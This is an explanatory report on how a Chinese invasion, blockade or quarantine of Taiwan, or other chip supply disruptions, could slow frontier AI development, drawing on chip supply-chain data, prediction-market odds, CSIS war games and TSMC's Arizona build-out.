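# Would a War over Taiwan or a Chip Supply Disruption Slow Frontier AI?

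## What does frontier AI need from Taiwan?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. It runs on specialised processors, almost all of which come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds chips to other firms' designs and has most of its factories in Taiwan. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as its territory. TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil* describes the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield", on the idea that the chips are too valuable for China to risk an attack and valuable enough for the United States to defend the island.

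If the shield failed, the supply of chips might fail too. People who work on AI safety care about this because many of them think AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A loss of chips might give alignment researchers time to catch up. It might also put AI development under the control of governments that are at war and in a hurry. None of this is a reason to want a war, which would be a catastrophe whatever its effect on AI.

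### Compute and how to count it

AI chips provide compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips working together in data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research institute that collects data on AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

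Training a model, the long calculation that turns data into a working system, takes compute, and so does answering each question users ask it. Researchers also need compute for experiments, because they usually test an idea on small models before trying it on a large one. All of this work competes for the same chips. A company that received a fifth fewer chips than planned would have to choose between a smaller training run, fewer experiments and fewer paying users, and paying users help fund the next order of chips.

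Chips differ a lot in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. For example, according to Epoch AI's figures, the H100 cost about six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. One H100 therefore does the work of roughly a hundred P100s, which makes a P100 about 0.01 H100-equivalents. The conversion is a bit rough. Chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, so the multiple depends on the number format, and it leaves out differences in memory and networking.

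### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell generation of AI chips, introduced in 2024, in the United States. Three other American companies, Google, Amazon and AMD, design the main alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Three firms hold 74% of the market for the specialised software that engineers use to design the circuits, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how concentrated each step of AI production is. American firms also lead the wider market for design software, reusable circuit designs and design services. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* puts their share at more than 40%, though its data are from around 2021.

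Akimitsu measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier AI models scores only about 1,150. Design software scores 2,030, and the scores keep rising further back along the supply chain, towards the factory.

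The limiting step is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML would survive a war over Taiwan and has other customers, but the machines already in Taiwanese factories, which can weigh 165 tons each, might not survive.

Frontier AI depends on Taiwan mainly because of those factories, or fabs, which build up circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC's fabs make the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Huawei is the main exception. Its chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

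How much of this work happens in Taiwan itself is harder to pin down than the usual statistic suggests. That statistic is 92% of leading-edge logic chips, where "leading-edge" means made with the newest processes and "logic" means chips that calculate rather than store. Akimitsu repeats it in 2026 but takes it from a 2021 source. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, citing the American industry association, gives Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31% for 2022, counting every process below 10 nanometres. (The nanometre label is the name of a process generation, and smaller means newer.)

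More recent figures exist, but they measure other things:

- TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. This takes in old processes as well as new ones, and it counts TSMC's plants abroad.
- Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, from December 2026, credits TSMC with more than 90% of leading-edge chips, and reports that it makes nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in Taiwan.

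The leading AI chips through 2025 used wafers from TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre processes, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, so the 2-nanometre share is not yet very relevant. Samsung and Intel brought 2-nanometre products to market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but these were a phone processor and a laptop processor. A rival that can make circuits this small is still some way from making AI chips by the million. TSMC's plant now running in Japan makes only 22- and 28-nanometre products, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, but its first Arizona fab runs a 4-nanometre process. Roughly, then, nearly all AI chips in 2026 other than Huawei's come from TSMC, and most of those come from Taiwan.

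Frontier AI's reliance on Taiwan will change slowly. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Taiwan's economics ministry has projected that the island will still have 80% of advanced capacity in 2036 and the United States 20%, as UDN's *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米* reported.

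A finished logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so Korean firms hold about five-sixths of the market. The market has become slightly less concentrated, since Akimitsu scores HBM at 4,174 on his concentration index and the newer shares give about 3,900.

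The Korean memory then goes to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to the processor. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". According to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, TSMC bonds the logic dies and memory stacks onto an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base and tests it. A Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight memory stacks, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* notes, and takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

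TSMC does about 90% of this packaging, on Akimitsu's figures. The dependence on Taiwan is arguably worse than in wafer production, because TSMC still does all of its advanced packaging in Asia. Mint points out that a chip made in Arizona has to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use it. The American company GlobalFoundries is due to make interposers in New York State from 2028, but its agreement with TSMC does not cover bonding, assembly and testing. Intel has a competing method, EMIB-T, and Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel is preparing to raise output for products due in 2027. Until these alternatives arrive in volume, a shortage of packaging can delay a chip even when the silicon and memory are ready.

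The last step is server assembly. Workers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into racks with networking, power and cooling. The racks then go to data centres, many of them in the United States. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, but they do it in several countries, and it requires nothing as hard to replace as an EUV machine. The work is already spreading. Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) lists AI-server businesses among the main sources of a planned US$20 billion of extra Taiwanese investment in America.

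### Four kinds of disruption

"A Taiwan crisis" can mean several things, and they would not take away the same chips.

An invasion that destroyed the fabs would end Taiwan's production of new chips, and the lost supply would not return until the plants were rebuilt there or replaced elsewhere. The packaging lines and the unfinished chips in them would also be lost. Chips already in data centres abroad would keep working and stay useful for some time. Epoch AI found that the median gap between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Today's AI systems could therefore keep running, but there would be no new chips from Taiwan to expand computing capacity or replace old hardware.

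A blockade is the use of force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan. The fabs would still stand, but Korean memory could not get in, finished chips could not get out, and the island, which imports nearly all of its fuel, would have to ration electricity. Some chips would be stuck partway through production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a model of what each chip designer consumes, counts Blackwell chips that had their silicon but not yet their memory or packaging at the end of September 2025. The main difference from an invasion is that production could restart once traffic resumed, if the equipment and staff were unharmed. A quarantine is a milder version that China would enforce by inspecting traffic. It might barely affect AI chip shipments or might stop them completely, depending on what the inspectors let through.

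Export controls, by contrast, are laws that forbid the sale of chips or chipmaking tools to a particular country, or require a license for it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. The targeted country loses access, but world production may hardly change, because other buyers are waiting. At a ceremony in Arizona in December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to his customers that he had no more wafers to share with them. If controls on both sides go far enough, the American and Chinese technology supply chains will separate, which is called decoupling. Huawei's separate manufacturing chain is already a step in that direction.

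A key input could also run short without an attack on Taiwan. It could be natural gas for Taiwan's power stations or helium, which chipmakers use for cooling and other steps. It could also be gallium, a metal of which China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. Such a shortage would cut off a portion of new chips for as long as it lasted, and it could affect Korean memory plants as well as Taiwanese fabs.

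Akimitsu argues that the danger with such inputs is that they become unavailable at any price, because the chip then can't be made. Price increases matter less. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Doubling the price of a material that makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost therefore adds about 0.1%, which no AI company would notice. This seems right for gallium or helium, but not for every input. HBM is a large part of a chip's cost, so a memory shortage would make chips much more expensive well before the supply ran out. TSMC seems worried about availability too. Observer reports that the company has begun talks with suppliers about equipment with fewer rare-earth components, in case China restricts exports.

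### Slower AI and safer AI

Any of these disruptions would slow frontier AI only if fewer new chips left AI companies with less compute than they were counting on, and if less compute slowed gains in what AI systems can do. Either effect could be weaker than it looks. AI companies might outbid phone and car makers for the remaining chips, or find methods that get more out of the compute they already have. The answer should be the length of the delay, which could be quite different for American and Chinese developers.

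A long delay would not necessarily make frontier AI safer. Alignment researchers also need compute and advanced models to study, and a government that lost its chip supply in a war might use its remaining chips for secret military work. A two-year delay caused by a blockade could leave the world worse prepared for frontier AI, while a delay of only a few months could be valuable if it came at the right moment. Fab capacity and chip counts are good evidence of how long a delay would last, but they are little help in predicting how companies, researchers and governments would use the time.

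## How likely is a Taiwan crisis, and could AI help cause it?

Nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a war over Taiwan. Betting prices, pooled forecasts and the judgements of intelligence agencies together suggest that an invasion before 2030 is unlikely but far from remote, and that a blockade is more likely.

### The odds

Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, gets the most attention. In January 2026 its traders put the chance of an invasion by the end of that year at 13%, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). By May they had lowered it to 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). They put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 20% in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the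 AI investment boom*, and at 15.5% in June, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026).

Manifold is a similar site that uses play money. Its market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* was at 35% in about April 2026. Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. In November 2025, its users' pooled forecast on *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) was 10% for an invasion before 2028. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast for a full-scale blockade was 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035.

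Much of the spread in the estimates comes from their different deadlines. If the chance of an event over T years is P, and the risk is the same every year, then the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The last column of the table shows this yearly risk.

| Event | Deadline | Platform and source | Date of odds | Odds | Rough yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | End of 2026 | Polymarket, in Asianet Newsable | January 2026 | 13% | 13% |
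| Invasion | End of 2026 | Polymarket, in dnoticias.pt | May 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | Polymarket, in The Straits Times | Spring 2026 | 20% | 12% |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | Polymarket, in TradingPedia | June 2026 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Invasion | End of 2029 | Manifold | April 2026 | 35% | 11% |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | Metaculus, question by casens | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Blockade | End of 2029 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
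| Blockade | End of 2034 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 70% | 12% |

On this measure the betting sites roughly agree, and Metaculus is the outlier on invasion. Its gap with Manifold can't come from definitions, because Manifold's market pays out according to how the Metaculus question resolves. The two sites probably just attract different forecasters. Some of the markets are also thinly traded. The Polymarket contract for 2027 had only $916,064 of trading by June, and on the 2026 contract a single trader held 790,122 "yes" shares, worth about $108,300.

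American intelligence agencies publish their judgements without giving odds. In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concluded that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. It also thinks Chinese officials recognise that a seaborne invasion would carry a high risk of failure. Kowalewski, in *Washington’s China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found none of this particularly surprising.

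The assessment is compatible with a market price of 10% or 15% because it concerns current plans. Those plans can change, and a war can also grow out of an incident. The assessment is little help on blockades because its passage on Taiwan does not mention them. The National Interest (2026) criticised the agencies for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

The year 2027 became prominent because of China's military readiness. In late 2025, the Pentagon believed China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by then, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). That preparation may be running late. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) pointed out that purges had left China's top military body with two men, both with other large jobs, and that the army had not adopted the joint training it would need for a blockade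 or an invasion. But he also raised the possibility that China's leader, Xi Jinping, removed his top general because the general thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a deadline of 2035.

The most recent evidence is a Reuters report of 1 October 2026, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*. Current and former American officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, mainly because the purges had set back the army and Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They thought the danger could rise afterwards if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth term.

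The yearly risk of invasion is probably lower through 2027 and higher from 2028, rather than steady. A rate of 5% to 11% a year would imply a roughly 15% to 30% chance of invasion between October 2026 and the end of 2029, with most of that risk in 2028 and 2029.

The blockade figures are weaker evidence because only 90 people had answered that question, compared with 886 for invasion, and their answers predate the purge of the top general in January 2026. The two sets of odds also can't be added together, because an invasion would almost certainly involve a blockade. Metaculus users gave only a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. If this forecast and the blockade forecast are both about right, at least two-thirds of the blockades these forecasters expect would not lead to conquest by then.

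### War for older reasons

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI chips, and a war might have nothing to do with them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case to people who forecast AI. China is building special barges for landing troops and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may expect slower growth and a demographic crisis to weaken China relative to the United States, and Xi may want unification as his legacy. The post cites odds of 22% on Manifold, a prediction market, for an invasion by the end of 2027. Its author, who claims no expertise on China, thought this a bit high and had bet in that market.

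If AI far beyond human ability does not arrive until the 2030s, a war over Taiwan could start in the several years before the American or Chinese government takes such systems seriously. AI forecasters tend to assume instead that any such war would be largely about AI. In one scenario, China does not blockade the island until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

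The claim about motive is well supported. According to the officials who spoke to Reuters, Beijing is mainly waiting for its army to recover and for an election result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) likewise argues that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed and would want it even without any economic benefit.

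The case for a war starting before governments care about AI has weakened. In May 2026 the two governments agreed that AI safety measures are important, and they then planned a first official dialogue on AI. This doesn't prove that either leader expects AI to surpass people, but if an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, there is much less time left for a war to start first.

### A strike at the American lead

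A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, apply this idea to AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Leaders come to believe that superior AI will bring decisive economic and military advantages.
2. The American lead depends on chips from Taiwan, while export controls have left China short of them.
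3. A halt to production in Taiwan would therefore slow the United States and give China a chance to catch up.
4. This opportunity shrinks as TSMC expands in Arizona, although meaningful American independence from Taiwan is unlikely before 2030.
5. If Beijing concludes that it is falling irrevocably behind, it has a reason to act while the opportunity lasts.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present this as an extra motive and expect politics to remain the main one. They aren't sure that Xi thinks human-level AI is close, and note that China's economy is fragile and its army untested. Beijing may also think talk of such AI is hype, and seems more interested in applying AI to fields like robotics.

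The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. A country planning to seize TSMC's fabs would be unlikely to stop relying on them first, so this is a good objection to the idea that China would invade to capture chip production. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are worried about China denying chips to the United States, and the rule could add to that worry because China would lose less from the fabs' destruction if it no longer needed TSMC.

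A stronger reason for doubt is that the argument requires Chinese leaders to feel desperate, and the American lead in AI seems to be only a matter of months. The lead appeared to narrow further after the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. If China is slightly behind and catching up, its leaders have little reason to risk a huge war.

Beijing would also struggle to time a war meant to stop an American breakthrough in AI. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so if China waited for clear signs of a breakthrough, it would probably be too late to prevent one. If it acted years earlier, it would be starting a war on a guess about how the technology would develop. Fear of American AI therefore seems a weak reason for war on its own, though it might tip a decision that was already close.

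### Does dependence on chips deter war?

The silicon shield argument, by contrast, holds that both powers would lose too much from a war to risk one. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, agree that trade can deter war but think the amount of trade matters less than whether anyone can replace the goods. Russia redirected its energy exports after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, with manageable disruption. It also wanted resources there that an army can seize and use, such as gas and farmland.

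Fabs are different because they depend on chokepoints, which are inputs with only one practical supplier, whether a firm or a country. Besides ASML's machines, TSMC needs foreign chemicals and design software. Pham and Scholten point out that if TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would give China a reason to invade. Since it can't, China would capture factories it couldn't keep running.

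This is a convincing argument against an invasion to capture chip production, but a much weaker one against an attack meant to deny chips to the United States, because idle fabs would achieve that goal.

The deterrent also requires China to have something to lose. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that interdependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect their access to markets and resources to continue. Export controls have already taken away much of China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. The Straits Times column suggests that, as a result, China may have less to lose by disrupting the American supply. China's own chipmakers still rely on foreign suppliers and would probably lose them in a war, so some deterrent remains, but it is weaker than before the controls.

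The American AI industry's dependence on Taiwan's chips may now deter war mainly by giving the United States more reason to intervene. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for the United States than for China, and American intelligence agencies expect China to consider whether the United States would intervene. New fabs in Arizona would weaken the American reason to intervene, but they would also reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan. It is hard to know which effect would matter more.

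Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to a blockade. China could leave the fabs intact and offer to lift the blockade in return for concessions. The LessWrong post suggests these could include looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology.

### Evidence from a role-playing game

No government has yet had to decide whether to fight over AI chips, so some researchers have studied the choice with games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe Intelligence Rising, a game they ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

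Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree". The tree ends in AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using dice and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

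In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason China moved on Taiwan, and the Chinese team used force to seize TSMC's fabs. This set American and other Western companies back significantly, and in some games China gained compute by restarting production. Yet the struggle over Taiwan usually did not decide the game. Supply disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and made the teams trust each other less. In quite a few games, there was a clear case of the preventive motive, when the side in second place attacked near the end to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI.

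That third of games does not mean a one-in-three chance of war. The findings rest largely on the memories of the three facilitators, who had helped design the game and had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly in Europe and the United States, and many worked on AI or were training to. Such players are likely to think of chips in a game about a race to advanced AI, and they suffer nothing if their invasion fails. The ability to restart captured fabs also makes an attack more attractive than it would be if Pham and Scholten are right about chokepoints.

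In the games, players representing a Chinese government short of compute repeatedly saw Taiwan as a solution. Because the motive occurs to people easily, the scenario is worth planning for, though the games are weak evidence of how Xi would weigh the risks.

### Why the cause matters

A war over Taiwan fought for reasons that predate AI could interrupt AI development at any stage. One could estimate the delay by projecting AI's existing path and working out how the loss of chips would change it. A war over AI would be most likely when AI was already advanced and both states were racing to develop it, because those conditions would cause the war.

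Suppose, for illustration, that the long-running dispute over Taiwan creates a 5% risk of war every year, and that fear of American AI adds another 5% in years when the AI race looks decisive. War is then twice as likely in those years, and about half the wars that start in them are about AI. An estimate that assumes war starts in an average year would miss much of what makes a war over AI different.

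If a war began during an AI race, companies would already have large stocks of chips and powerful models. Governments might quickly move the remaining chips into state AI programmes, and data centres could become targets, since each side would be trying to slow the other down. Without the war, the race that had frightened one government enough to fight would have continued, so any delay should be measured against that race rather than against calm AI development.

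The most likely crisis probably combines the old dispute over Taiwan with the AI race. A war in 2028 or later might start over Taiwan's election and China's old claim to the island, but the governments involved would already treat AI as a contest. The LessWrong post also warns that leaders could become convinced of AI's importance during the fighting, and that attacks on fabs and secret state programmes could follow. Even if the initial loss of chips had nothing to do with the AI race, the race would still shape how both governments responded.

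## How much chip production would stop, and how soon could it be replaced?

A blockade could stop nearly all of Taiwan's chip production within about two months without damaging any fabs, because the island would run short of fuel for its power stations. Production could restart within months of the fuel's return. If an invasion destroyed the fabs, fabs in other countries might restore some of the AI chip supply within two or three years, but regaining the lost volume would probably take five to ten.

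Taiwan imports roughly 98% of its energy, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. Liquefied natural gas generates almost half of its electricity and imported coal another 30%. Taiwan can store a few months' worth of coal but only a few weeks' worth of gas.

Fabs are vulnerable to power cuts because their machines, and the filters that keep dust off the circuits, run day and night. A leading-edge wafer also takes months to process, so a sudden stop can ruin months of work.

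The most detailed study of what would happen is *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), which describes 26 war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The games are set in 2028 and open with China declaring a zone around Taiwan that ships may enter only after inspection at a Chinese port. A full game covers 20 weeks in one-week turns. Models calculate which merchant ships are available, how many get past Chinese forces, and how their cargo affects Taiwan's electricity supply and economy. The designers fixed how far each side would escalate in 21 games, from boarding ships without firing to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland and American bases, and let the players decide in the other five. All the games assume that Taiwan resists and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

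### Quarantine

In the mildest war games, which resemble a quarantine, China's coast guard and maritime militia board ships without opening fire, and Taiwan's military can defeat them without outside help. But shipping companies could still stop sailing. In the study's opening scenario, commercial traffic to Taiwan stops after China boards and seizes several ships.

Chips are small and valuable enough to export by air, but Taiwan's coal and gas have to arrive by sea. If the inspectors let fuel through, TSMC might suffer only delays. If they held up the gas tankers, the fabs could lose power even while finished chips could still be flown out. Fox News reported that two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think such an "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks and force its leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers.

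Taiwan could still run some fabs on half its usual electricity if the government shut down other industries first. The government would have good reason to do so, because chips are a large part of why other countries might help Taiwan. AI chip production could therefore be among the last to stop.

China could also aim a quarantine at the chips themselves. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a recording of the war games' launch, retired admiral Scott Swift pointed out that a quarantine is not an act of war under international law. Beijing could present it as a domestic matter and cite violations of Chinese law, including laws on making or exporting chips. Taiwan might then still have power but be unable to export its most advanced chips.

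### Blockade

In every CSIS scenario, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal ran out after 7 weeks and oil after 20. CSIS also calculated that if nothing got through, electricity production would fall to 20% of normal by week 9, only enough for emergency services. At that level, all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking (Defense News, 2025).

The fabs would probably stop between the second and ninth weeks, depending on how the government rationed power once the gas ran out and on how much coal was in stock. Estimates of the coal stock range from about 40 days to a few months.

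Chao's projections for 2027, which Domino Theory describes, are slightly better for the island but not for its factories. They assume 14 days of gas and about 40 days of coal, which together would generate 20 terawatt-hours, less than Taiwan normally uses in a month. Renewable sources would add 70 terawatt-hours over a year, bringing the total to about 90, or a third of normal annual use. Chao thinks Taiwan could cut demand by 70% in wartime, so the island might keep some power, but a cut that deep would presumably include most chipmaking. The projections also depend on Taiwan meeting its renewable energy targets.

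Preparation could delay the shutdown a lot. In the CSIS calculation, Taiwan would still have 80% of its electricity in week eight, even with no deliveries, if it had larger fuel stocks and had made other preparations. It would be down to 20% by then if it had moved further from coal and nuclear power towards gas. Taiwan moved closer to this second scenario when it shut its last nuclear plant in May 2025.

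Whether power returned during a blockade would depend mainly on the United States. In the war games, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan when the United States did not intervene. In one game where American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys, electricity fell to 35% of normal but recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. The defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships. In a much worse game, China attacked the power grid, and Taiwan could meet only 24% of its electricity demand.

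Help would almost certainly arrive after Taiwan's gas had run out. Cancian suggests that the United States could spend a week or two putting together a coalition before taking direct military action. Gas tankers are the scarcest ships, and in the basic version of the war games Taiwan can buy only one a week. The American reserve fleet isn't very reliable, since only 24% of the ships in its quick-reaction force were ready to leave on time in recent drills.

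The games are better evidence about electricity than about chips. A fab with power still needs chemicals, industrial gases and spare parts, and the packaging lines need Korean memory. An airlift could do more for chip production than the games suggest. Cancian found aircraft a poor substitute for cargo ships because they could carry only a small percentage of Taiwan's daily deliveries. Planes therefore couldn't bring in enough fuel, but memory stacks and finished processors weigh very little. If the fabs had power and planes could still land, a few flights a week could bring in memory and take out a useful number of AI chips.

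After the blockade, TSMC would first need stable power, then time to clean and test its machines and start new wafers. Chips already waiting for packaging could be finished fairly soon. New ones would take several months to pass through the fab, so a four-month power cut could easily mean eight months without newly made AI chips.

### Invasion

An invasion would cause the same fuel shortage and also damage fabs, ports and power lines. It might also kill or scatter the engineers. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, argued in 2022 that an invader could not use the fabs even if they survived. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he told CNN, as DatacenterDynamics reported. His reason was that the fabs depend on foreign suppliers, as Pham and Scholten also describe, including for spare parts and software diagnosis.

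Liu had an interest in saying this, since it makes an invasion less attractive. But his argument is good because it doesn't depend on sabotage or on Taiwanese engineers refusing to work.

His claim applies to a fab under occupation. If Taiwan held out, or if foreign suppliers returned after a settlement, an intact fab could restart. Recovery might then be similar to recovery from a blockade, but with extra time to make repairs and replace lost staff. If the fighting wrecked the lithography machines, TSMC would have to wait for new ones, and it might make more sense to install them in another country.

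### What would be left outside Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona site is the most important backup because it uses TSMC's own processes, so Nvidia would not need to redesign its chips. The table combines details from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*.

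| Arizona plant | What it will make or do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First TSMC fab | 4-nanometre wafers | In mass production |
| Second TSMC fab | 3-nanometre wafers | Mass production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third TSMC fab | 2-nanometre family | Machines due from September 2027 |
| Fourth TSMC fab | 2-nanometre family | Early construction |
| Fifth TSMC fab | A later process, probably | Work began on 4 December; no production date |
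| Amkor plant | Packaging and testing | Production due in early 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Due by 2029 |

Only the first plant in this table is in production, but it seems to work well. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in April 2026 that its yield, the share of chips that work, was similar to that of the Taiwanese fabs, according to 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*. The second fab should take three or four quarters to reach mass production after its machines arrive. At the same pace, the third would start mass production in mid-2028.

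TSMC's other foreign plants would help less. The one running in Japan uses processes far too old for AI chips, and the one under construction in Germany will too. A second Japanese plant should eventually make 3-nanometre chips.

Samsung and Intel can make leading-edge chips, but Samsung's contract chipmaking revenue is about 8% of TSMC's, according to TrendForce's figures for mid-2026. Revenue is a rough guide to capacity, and much of TSMC's comes from chips for phones and other products, but Samsung still couldn't absorb TSMC's orders. Intel makes a lot of chips for its own products, so it may be able to take more outside orders than its small contract business suggests.

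Moving a design would also be slow. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026) points out that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. To move a chip to Samsung, Nvidia would have to obtain capacity promised to other customers, then redesign the chip for Samsung's process. It would then need new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and engineers would have to fix the defects that spoil early production. A company that had done some of this work before a war could switch much sooner.

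Samsung and Intel also buy supplies from Taiwan. Taiwanese companies such as Unimicron make package substrates, the layered boards under the finished chip. Gudeng, also Taiwanese, makes the sealed pods that keep EUV masks clean. Both products have suppliers elsewhere, such as Ibiden in Japan for substrates and Entegris in the United States for pods, so losing Taiwan would probably cause a long shortage rather than a complete halt. Samsung and Intel could therefore make fewer chips in the first year of a war than they do now.

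Korean memory production would probably survive a war confined to Taiwan, but it still depends partly on the island. In 2024 SK Hynix announced a plan to have TSMC make the base dies for HBM4, its next generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The base die is the logic chip at the bottom of the memory stack. Samsung makes its own. Even with plenty of HBM, manufacturers couldn't make AI chips without processors to attach it to.

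### Why Arizona isn't independent yet

The Arizona fab already makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, but many of its wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan were cut off, there would be nowhere to package those wafers.

A simple formula shows why new fabs alone don't solve this. If W is the number of AI chips for which there are processor dies, P the number that the packaging lines can handle and M the number for which there is memory, then output is the smallest of the three:

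output = min(W, P, M)

Suppose that Arizona made dies for 100,000 AI chips a month and Korea had memory for 300,000, but packaging lines outside Taiwan could handle only 10,000. Output would be 10,000 chips a month, and a second fab that doubled the number of dies would not raise it without more packaging capacity.

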